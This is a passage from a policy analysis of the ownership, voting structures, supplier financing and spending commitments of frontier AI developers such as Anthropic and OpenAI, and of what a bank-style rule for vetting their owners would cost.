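| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 0.1% | Cloud computing |
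| Micron | $1.0 billion | 0.1% | Makes memory chips for the industry |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 0.05% | Its group makes chips for the industry |

Anthropic could already have expected much of this money. Zinner calculates that the purchases by Google and AMD used up $12.5 billion of financing the two companies had promised earlier. Nvidia had also agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. If its purchase fulfilled that agreement, as Cape Fear Advisors suspects, only $3.5 billion of the $26.0 billion was new. The sale still helped Anthropic, because the company no longer had to meet conditions to get the cash from Google and AMD.

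Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unconnected buyer. If one buyer bought Amazon's whole stake, it would own about 18 percent of Class A and have about 9 percent of the general votes. The Federal Reserve accepted similar shares in banks in 2008, but generally only if the investor sold them in small blocks or in a broad public offering.

### Influence without votes

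Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." It warned that the three might put their own computing needs or those of other customers ahead of Anthropic's, and might learn things about Anthropic that would help their own products.

These cloud companies also control an important route to Anthropic's customers. Many businesses buy Claude through their cloud accounts, and the cloud companies keep a fee. Such sales rose from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

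Anthropic's suppliers also depend on Anthropic, because it is a huge customer and Amazon's stake alone was worth about $161 billion at the offering price. A supplier that harmed Anthropic would also damage its own investment. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but that this is no evidence they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic. The Federal Reserve treated large business ties as a possible source of influence over a bank, whether or not anyone had used that influence.

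### Loans, leases and supplier finance

Anthropic also gets computing power without selling shares. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion of chips. It can sell $10 billion of shares and owe the buyers no scheduled payments. Or a supplier can buy the chips and lease them to the developer for five years. If the supplier charges 9 percent interest and expects the chips to be worthless at the end, the rent is about $2.6 billion a year, or $12.9 billion in total. The developer gives up no ownership by leasing, but it must pay the rent even if its revenue falls.

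Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125 billion of rent over five years, and has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards that rent. Anthropic never gets this money in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It issues a note to Broadcom instead of paying, and Broadcom normally adds interest of 9 percent a year to the debt every quarter. The rate rises to 13 percent for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. A $1 billion note at the normal rate would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

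Broadcom thus owns less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's equity but may become one of its largest creditors.

Other suppliers have promised money in stages:

- Google agreed to provide up to $30 billion and could make it depend on revenue targets. After the November sale, $10 billion was still available.
- AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. It has $2.5 billion left to provide.
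- Amazon had $15 billion left on a separate financing agreement in July 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

These arrangements mix debt, shares and sales. They can make it cheaper for Anthropic to grow, because a supplier may accept a lower return on its investment if it also expects to sell more chips. They also give the supplier some control over when the money arrives, which ordinary holders of Class A shares lack.

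### Anthropic's commitments and losses

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments. Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion within the first year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

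The commitments to its three cloud suppliers come to at least $278.5 billion:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Last year of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | 2036 |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | 2033 |

Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the computing power. It can end each contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

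A spending commitment by Anthropic can help a supplier borrow to build a data center, though it brings no money into Anthropic. In that case, lenders finance the building, the supplier owns it, and Anthropic pays for it over many years. A list of Anthropic's shareholders would not include those lenders.

Anthropic needs cash less than its reported losses suggest. Its net loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $23.3 billion, but its operating loss was only $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Most of the difference probably came from Amazon's notes. These convert into a fixed number of shares, so the liability in Anthropic's accounts grows when its share price rises. Each $1 rise adds about $1.8 billion to the liability for the original notes, though Anthropic pays nothing.

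Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand at the time of its October filing, according to Mowshowitz. The November sales added roughly $117 billion after fees. Together these sums cover little more than a quarter of its commitments. Revenue will have to pay for most of the rest, so if revenue grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, the company will have to raise more money or renegotiate.

### OpenAI

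OpenAI relies on its foundation for control, while Anthropic relies on its founders and a trust. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would own about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. By the end of 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, owned about 11 percent. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so its power does not depend on how many shares it owns.

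OpenAI then raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, of which $35 billion depended on conditions, while Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. At that valuation, investors in the round bought about 14 percent of the company. If Microsoft took no part, its stake fell from 27 to about 23 percent. An investor can therefore drop below a 25 percent threshold without selling any shares, and a rule that uses such a threshold must specify whether that investor still has the duties of control.

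Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI may matter more than the exact size of its stake. Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. AIStockWire counts a total of $730.4 billion in computing contracts for OpenAI. The largest, for about $300 billion, is with Oracle. Oracle supplies OpenAI with far more computing power than Amazon does, but it was not one of the main investors in the 2026 sale. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI come to about $138 billion, calculated by subtracting Anthropic's minimum from AIStockWire's total for Amazon.

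Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each supply and invest in two competing developers, though Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is tiny. An owner with stakes in several competitors may care less about which one wins and may also learn the plans of each.

### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026. It then raised $85.7 billion in a public offering in June, according to Inquisitr. Buyers got a stake in rockets, satellites and AI together, so the whole sum can't be counted as money for AI. Before the merger, Musk owned about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and had about 79 percent of its votes. SpaceX sold only about 5 percent of the company in the offering, far too little to threaten Musk's control.

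Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory sell no shares of their own because their parent companies pay for them, and neither parent needed new shareholders to fund its investment in 2025. Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion in cash that year, and the company spent about $91 billion on data centers and other long-term assets. Meta generated about $116 billion and spent about $72 billion.

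Founders control both parent companies, Alphabet and Meta, through shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes in Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent in Meta. They got these votes long before either company spent heavily on AI, and a rule that applied only to new purchases would not affect them.

Even Meta has used outside finance for some of its data centers. In October 2025 it sold $30 billion of bonds. It also set up a joint venture for a large data center in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture, but their investors get no votes in Meta.

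### Who passes 5, 10 and 25 percent

The table shows the largest holders for which figures exist and two suppliers that own very little. The OpenAI stakes are from late 2025 unless the table gives an estimate for 2026.

| Holder | Share of equity | Share of general votes | Power over the board | Main supply contracts | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | About 13% | About 60% | Elect 3 of 7 directors | None | 25% of votes, 10% of equity |
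| Anthropic's trust | None | None | Elects 4 of 7 directors | None | None |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | None | None through its shares | At least $110 billion | 10% of equity |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | None | None through its shares | At least $121.3 billion | 10% of equity |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | 0.9% | None | None through its shares | Chips, partly through others | None |
| Broadcom in Anthropic | 0.1% | None | None through its shares | $125 billion of rent | None |
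| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, perhaps 22% in 2026 | Not public | Appoints the directors | None | 25% of equity in 2025 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27%, perhaps 23% in 2026 | Not public | No power to appoint | $250 billion | 25% of equity in 2025 |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | 11%, perhaps 13% in 2026 | Not public | No power to appoint | Partner in data centers | 10% of equity |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to about 6% | Not public | No power to appoint | About $138 billion | 5% of equity if it pays in full |
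| Elon Musk in SpaceX, before the merger | 42% | 79% | Elects the directors | None | 25% of both |
| Page and Brin in Alphabet | About 12% | Just over 50% | Elect the directors | None | 25% of votes, 10% of equity |
| Mark Zuckerberg in Meta | About 13% | About 61% | Elects the directors | None | 25% of votes, 10% of equity |

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic each exceed 10 percent only if a rule counts nonvoting shares. Broadcom meets neither a voting nor an equity threshold, although its rent from Anthropic is larger than the minimum Anthropic has promised either Amazon or Google. A test based on percentages of general votes or equity would not cover the trust, even though the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. The bank control test would, because it also covers anyone who controls the election of a majority of directors.

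Buying enough voting shares to reach even the lowest threshold is expensive. At the offering price, 5 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares would cost about $36 billion. Because those shares carry only half of the general votes, 5 percent of the general votes would cost about twice as much. Few private equity funds could spend that much on one company, and most of the suppliers in the private sale have invested much less.

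### How much of the new money came with votes

Anthropic's November sales, SpaceX's offering and OpenAI's early 2026 sale together raised about $325 billion. Roughly $177 billion came from public offerings of voting shares and $26 billion from non-voting shares. OpenAI has not published the voting terms of the shares it sold for the other $122 billion. None of the buyers got the power to elect a director against the wishes of Anthropic's founders, Musk or OpenAI's foundation. On the available evidence, investors have been willing to supply very large sums without getting control.

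Investors may still value votes. They accepted these terms when AI companies were growing quickly and their shares were in demand. A developer in trouble might have to offer board seats or vetoes, as Washington Mutual and National City did in 2008.

The public record also has less detail on contracts than on shares. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets behind Google's funding, chip prices and some of the prices at which loans convert into shares. US securities rules let a company withhold such details if it treats them as confidential and considers them immaterial to investors. Without the revenue targets, outsiders cannot tell how easily Google could refuse to pay.

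Some relationships are hard to find. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. The two sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai.

The largest gap in public information concerns OpenAI, which has not published a prospectus. AIStockWire could not find cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's computing contracts, so outsiders don't know how much of the $730.4 billion OpenAI must pay if its growth slows. OpenAI sent US regulators a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 but said a public offering might "be a while." It will have to disclose who its large shareholders are and what voting rights they hold before it can go public.

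## What an ownership-vetting rule would cost an AI developer

No bill introduced in Congress in 2025 or 2026 appears to require government approval for the owners of AI developers. The closest bills would only make developers disclose their owners. The cost of a vetting rule would depend mostly on whether it counted only votes or also counted nonvoting shares and supply contracts. A rule that counted only votes would have applied to none of the outside money Anthropic raised in November 2026. One that covered suppliers could have applied to about 90 percent of the money OpenAI raised earlier that year.

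### Existing laws and bills

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would require large frontier developers to file a yearly statement with the Commerce Department. Developers count as large if they have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A listed developer would name only owners of 50 percent or more. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". The Commerce Department could not reject any of the owners named.

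The higher threshold for listed companies would exclude most of the owners that matter. Anthropic would have to name Amazon and Google if it were private, but it is now listed and neither company owns close to half of it. The bill's definitions also leave unclear whether an "interest" means votes or a claim on profits, so Anthropic may or may not have to name the founders' company, which has 50.1 percent of the general votes and no claim on profits.

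New York has already passed a similar requirement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file, compared with $10,000 in the federal bill. Both fines are small for a company that raises tens of billions of dollars.

Most other proposals concern models rather than owners. A bill by Senator Warner would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release but would not require the agency's approval, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make the public a large owner but would not vet other owners.

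Foreign-investment laws come closer to owner vetting. The US government can already review a foreign buyer that would gain control of an AI developer. The UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* lists AI among 17 sensitive areas subject to mandatory notification. Buyers in these areas, domestic or foreign, must notify the government when they pass 25 percent of a company's shares or votes. But the UK government plans to narrow the requirement for AI, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

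From January 17, 2028, every EU country will have to screen foreign purchases of companies working on certain AI technologies, as Loyens & Loeff's *A mandatory minimum scope* explains. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* describes the focus as general-purpose AI relevant to space or defense. Under these laws, governments check whether a buyer threatens national security or public order. The laws do not require an approved owner to support the company financially or give up its other businesses, the duties that kept most private equity funds from controlling banks.

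### The threshold for control

The bank control test applies to any class of voting shares, so at Anthropic it would cover the founders' company and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, each of which owns the only share in its class. It would not cover any outside investor.

If the rule also copied the Bank Holding Company Act's exemption for individuals, it would not cover Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Page or Sergey Brin when they hold their shares personally. Vetting these founders would cost little capital, since new money comes mostly from other people. The rule's cost depends on how many outside investors it covers.

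The two largest share sales by AI developers in 2026 give a rough idea of what the rule would cost a developer. The table assumes that the rule counts nonvoting shares and that an investor above the threshold needs approval for every further purchase.

| Who needs approval | Anthropic, November ($119.5 billion) | OpenAI, early 2026 ($122 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of 25 percent of the equity | None | None, if Microsoft took no part |
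| Owners of 10 percent | $10 billion from Google (8 percent) | $30 billion from SoftBank (25 percent) |
| Owners of 5 percent | $10 billion from Google (8 percent) | $80 billion from SoftBank and Amazon (66 percent) |
| Owners of 5 percent, and suppliers with any stake | $24.5 billion from five companies (21 percent) | $110 billion from SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia (90 percent) |

The OpenAI figures include $35 billion that Amazon promised only on certain conditions. The same rule would have covered much more of OpenAI's round than of Anthropic's, because OpenAI sold its shares privately to a few very large investors, while Anthropic sold most of its shares to the public. A developer can get around a strict vetting rule if it can sell shares on the stock market, which younger developers usually can't do.

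### Duties after approval

If an AI rule copied the limit on a bank owner's other business, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank could not control a developer. Alphabet would have to give up either Google DeepMind or its advertising business, and Meta would face the same choice over its AI laboratory. The rule would cut both laboratories off from the parents that pay for their research.

A duty of support would need a different purpose, because AI developers have no insured depositors to protect. It could require a controlling owner to pay for damage that the developer could not cover. Suppose an investor has a $10 billion stake and guarantees up to $5 billion. If it has a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay the full amount, the guarantee costs it an average of $50 million a year, or 0.5 percent of its stake. A slightly lower share price could make up for that. An unlimited guarantee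 is much harder to price, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the investor owns. Even a limited guarantee can deter an investor, as when Blackstone gave up a $7.8 billion purchase over a backup promise of $400 million.

Large technology companies are the owners best able to honor such a duty, but they are also the developers' suppliers and competitors. A rule that required owners to have both ample capital and no conflicts of interest would leave very few acceptable ones.

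Regulators can also attach conditions to an individual approval. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, can do so when it approves their owners. In the year to March 2026, the British government issued nine final orders under its investment law, and eight let the deal go ahead on conditions, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?*. The conditions included requirements on corporate governance and information security. An AI regulator could similarly make an investor promise not to seek copies of unreleased models or push for early release dates. An investor that wanted only a financial return would lose little by agreeing.

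### Nonvoting equity

A rule that ignored nonvoting shares would exempt Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, whatever its threshold. If it counted all equity, a 10 percent threshold would cover both stakes, and a 25 percent threshold would cover neither.

Investors in banks often kept their stakes just below the threshold, and investors in AI developers could do the same. Google would have to sell about $39 billion of Anthropic shares, and Amazon about $52 billion, to get down to 9.9 percent at the November offering price. Other investors would have to buy almost as much as the public bought that month. Existing owners would fight hard for an exemption, and granting one would leave the two largest outside shareholders unvetted.

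Anthropic's Class N shares do not meet the resale limits in the Federal Reserve's 2008 policy, because their owner can sell them in a block of any size. A regulator following the Federal Reserve might therefore count them as voting shares from the start. Amazon would then have about 18 percent of Class A, still below the control threshold. The Federal Reserve would generally have let a bank investor in that position have a director, but Amazon's shares do not give it one at Anthropic.

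### Ties with suppliers

Business ties would cause Amazon and Google far more trouble than their shares. Google's contract with Anthropic would do badly on most of the Federal Reserve's tests for such ties, which concern size, market terms, freedom to deal with others and exit without a penalty:

- Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion, about 14 percent of all its commitments. Morgan Stanley's deposits at Herald National Bank could not exceed half a percent of the bank's total.
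- Outsiders cannot check whether the terms are normal, because Anthropic has kept some of its prices confidential.
- Anthropic can and does buy computing power from Google's competitors.
- Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computing power, and can leave only after a serious breach by Google.

Amazon's contract raises the same problems. Under a bank-style limit, both companies would have to shrink their contracts, sell shares or apply for approval as controlling owners, although neither has a general vote. Selling shares could also defeat the rule's purpose, because the shares would gain votes once sold.

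A limit on business ties might still miss some of the most important suppliers, such as Broadcom, which owns only 0.1 percent of Anthropic. A regulator could vet any company with a large contract, but it would then be vetting suppliers whether or not they were owners, including Oracle, which supplies OpenAI but isn't one of its main investors.

Regulating the terms of these contracts would be less disruptive than limiting their size. For example, a supplier that owned shares in the developer might have to keep the developer's plans from its own AI staff and show the regulator any conditions that let it withhold money. A right to leave without a penalty would cost the developer more. Suppliers rely partly on these commitments when they borrow to build data centers, so they would charge more for computing power if the developer could leave.

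### Investors acting together

The seven companies that bought Anthropic's nonvoting shares in November paid the same price on the same day. Together with Amazon, they own about 29 percent of Anthropic's equity. If a regulator treated the eight companies as one group, they would exceed a 25 percent threshold. Even the subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC, which owns 0.05 percent, could then face the duties of a controlling owner.

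These companies are unlikely to conspire to control Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing, and Nvidia and AMD compete in chips. Regulators tested bank consortia for agreements to vote together, but that test would reveal little about these eight companies, which have no general voting rights. They could put more pressure on Anthropic by agreeing to withhold chips, computing power or promised money. A useful rule would therefore look for agreements of that kind, and would state that buying shares in the same round is not enough to make investors a group. Without that assurance, every investor in a large round would have to worry about what the others might do later.

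### Speed

Under Britain's investment law, an ordinary buyer waited up to about two months for clearance in the year to March 2026. The government received 1,324 notifications that year, 16 percent more than the year before. According to A&O Shearman, the government typically took 11 working days to accept a compulsory filing as complete, up from seven. It then cleared 95.6 percent of the deals within the initial review period of 30 working days.

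A deal that needed a closer look typically took another 47 working days if the government cleared it without conditions, and another 97 if it did not. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* adds that the government increasingly asks for more information, which pauses the review period.

Only one buyer was refused that year, though these figures exclude investors who never applied. The British system also assesses buyers on narrower grounds than a bank regulator does. An AI regulator that had to judge an investor's competence, finances and supply contracts would probably need more time.

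In 2008, bank shares were falling, so investors risked overpaying while they waited for approval. If an AI developer's value is rising, the developer would bear more of the cost of a delay, because it would have sold its shares at an old price and still be waiting for the money.

### Illustration: a $100 billion round

The following example uses assumed figures to show how these costs add up. Let *K* be the capital that needs approval, *w* the share of it that investors withdraw, *p* the extra price of replacing that money, *c* the yearly cost of waiting, and *t* the wait in years. The cost of the rule is then:

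*Cost = K × [w × p + (1 − w) × c × t]*

A rule might cover only investors with large stakes, or it might also cover most suppliers. The 10 percent rule and the supplier rule in OpenAI's 2026 round differ in a similar way.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that needs approval | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Share that investors withdraw | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Extra price of replacing it | 10 percent | 20 percent |
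| Yearly cost of waiting | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Wait | 0.25 years | 0.25 years |
| Cost of replacing withdrawn money | $0.5 billion | $8 billion |
| Cost of waiting for the rest | $0.75 billion | $2 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$1.25 billion** | **$10 billion** |
| Shortfall if nobody replaces the money | $5 billion | $40 billion |

The broad rule costs eight times as much because it covers four times as much capital and each dollar covered costs twice as much. The cost per dollar is higher because more investors leave and their money is harder to replace.

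The last row may matter more than the total. If no one replaces the withdrawn money, the developer raises $95 billion under the narrow rule and $60 billion under the broad one. The $40 billion shortfall under the broad rule is more than half of what Anthropic must pay on its commitments within a year. A developer that far short would have to borrow, cancel orders or train smaller models.

An estimate of 20 percent for the yearly cost of waiting is probably too high for a developer that can borrow. Broadcom normally charges Anthropic 9 percent on its notes, and at that rate the narrow rule would cost about $0.84 billion. But waiting could cost a developer far more than 20 percent if it lost its place in the queue for chips.

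Not all of this cost is a loss to society. If a developer has to sell its shares more cheaply to replace an investor, its existing shareholders lose and the new ones gain. People who want frontier AI to develop more slowly might welcome a smaller funding round, although the money could go to a developer in a country without such a rule.

The benefit is harder to estimate. If we ignore that some of the cost is a transfer, a $10 billion rule would pay for itself by reducing the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The narrow rule would need to reduce it by an eighth of a point. Nobody knows whether vetting owners would have even that much effect. A developer would also pay the cost again each time it raised money.

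### Would vetting choke off funding?

AI developers raise more money at once than almost any company before them, and they get much of it from a few investors. If Amazon had withdrawn from OpenAI's 2026 round, OpenAI would have had to raise $50 billion elsewhere, which is more than the total value of the private equity deals with US banks that American Banker counted over almost five years. Developers also raise money often. Anthropic sold $65 billion of shares in May 2026 and almost twice as much in November, so a three-month review could have taken half the time between the two sales.

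Investors already pay for shares that give them little or no power, and this is no longer unusual outside AI either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That may be because strong companies find it easier to refuse investors votes, but buyers have had little reason to regret accepting the terms.

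This evidence is good for a rule that counts only votes, but much weaker for one that counts contracts. Suppliers may accept shares without votes because their contracts give them customers, information and some control over when the money arrives. If the rule took those away, some suppliers might no longer want the shares.

A votes-only rule would therefore be cheap, but it would mostly vet founders, Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation, who already have control. It would offer some protection against a future buyer trying to take control from them. It would not stop a supplier from slowing a developer down by withholding computing power.

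### How far banks are a fair comparison

US banks needed capital in 2008 because they were losing money, and investors could not tell what their loans were worth. Leading AI developers need capital because they are growing, and investors compete to buy their shares. A healthy developer should therefore find it easier to replace a lost investor than National City did when it sold shares 40 percent below the market price.

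AI developers would look more like the banks of 2008 if AI revenue fell short of expectations. If Anthropic could no longer afford its computing commitments, much of any new shareholder's money would go to suppliers, and the company would face the same debt overhang as a weak bank. It might then have to offer investors board seats and vetoes, and even a votes-only rule would begin to cost it money.

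The case for vetting owners is different for banks, because the government insures their deposits and can reasonably ask their owners to accept supervision and duties in return. The owners of AI developers get no such guarantee, so they have less reason to accept the government's conditions. But the lack of a public guarantee does not weaken the case for making them responsible, because the people a dangerous model might harm have no insurer either.

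Banks also borrow far more than AI developers do. A bank that must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of assets can support $12.50 of assets with each dollar of capital. If a vetting rule keeps out one dollar of capital, the bank may have to cut its lending by many times that amount. A developer that pays for its chips with shareholders' money loses about a dollar of spending for each dollar kept out. Each dollar a developer loses therefore does less damage to the wider economy than a dollar lost by a bank, though the developer could lose many more dollars.

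Bank regulators have also seen many owners lend a bank's money to their own businesses, and can check an applicant's record for similar behavior. There is no comparable history of owners pushing an AI developer into causing a disaster, so a new regulator would have to guess which investors were dangerous, and would probably refuse some safe ones and approve some dangerous ones.

### What the remedies give up

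A safe harbor would exempt passive investors who met published conditions, such as having no director, no veto and no access to unreleased models. In the illustration, if $60 billion of the $80 billion covered by the broad rule qualified, the cost would fall from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, a larger saving than any other remedy would produce.

How much an exemption for passive investors would save depends on whether suppliers qualify. The new EU rules exempt an investor that buys purely for financial return and does not intend to influence management, according to Loyens & Loeff. An ordinary fund could meet that condition, but its stake would usually be below the threshold for vetting anyway. Google could hardly claim that its stake in Anthropic had nothing to do with selling computing power. An exemption wide enough to include Google would save a lot of money, but it would leave one of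 the most influential investors unvetted. A regulator could reduce that risk by exempting only suppliers whose contracts met certain terms. It would also have to check how they behaved later, because an investor's intentions can change after it buys.

With advance clearance, a regulator could vet Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank before any particular funding round, much as the OCC approved investors before they bid for failed banks. If this removed the wait completely, the narrow rule would cost $0.5 billion instead of $1.25 billion. The broad rule would still cost $8 billion, since most of its cost comes from investors who leave. The regulator would approve investors before seeing the final deal. An acceptable owner could still sign a contract that gave it too much power, so the regulator would need a short second check of the terms. Clearance would also favor large companies that invest regularly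 over a newcomer that found a good opportunity but had no time to apply.

Halving the wait would save about $0.4 billion under the narrow rule and $1 billion under the broad one. A deadline would stop a regulator from delaying a deal indefinitely, but only if it covered the whole procedure. The British government had a target of five working days for accepting a filing as complete, but dropped it the day after reporting that acceptance was taking longer. The new EU rules allow 45 days for an initial review but set no limit for an in-depth one.

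If applications were approved automatically when the review deadline passed, an investor with a complicated structure would be more likely to get through unexamined. If they were refused automatically, a busy regulator could block a good investor by doing nothing. Under either rule, officials under pressure could pause the deadline by asking for more information.

A developer could also take the money first and give the investor its votes later, as Washington Mutual did with TPG in 2008. This would remove most of the wait, and Anthropic already has a suitable class of nonvoting shares. The regulator could still refuse the votes, but by then the developer might have spent the money and come to depend on the investor for more. A refusal would also have almost no effect on a supplier that never wanted votes.
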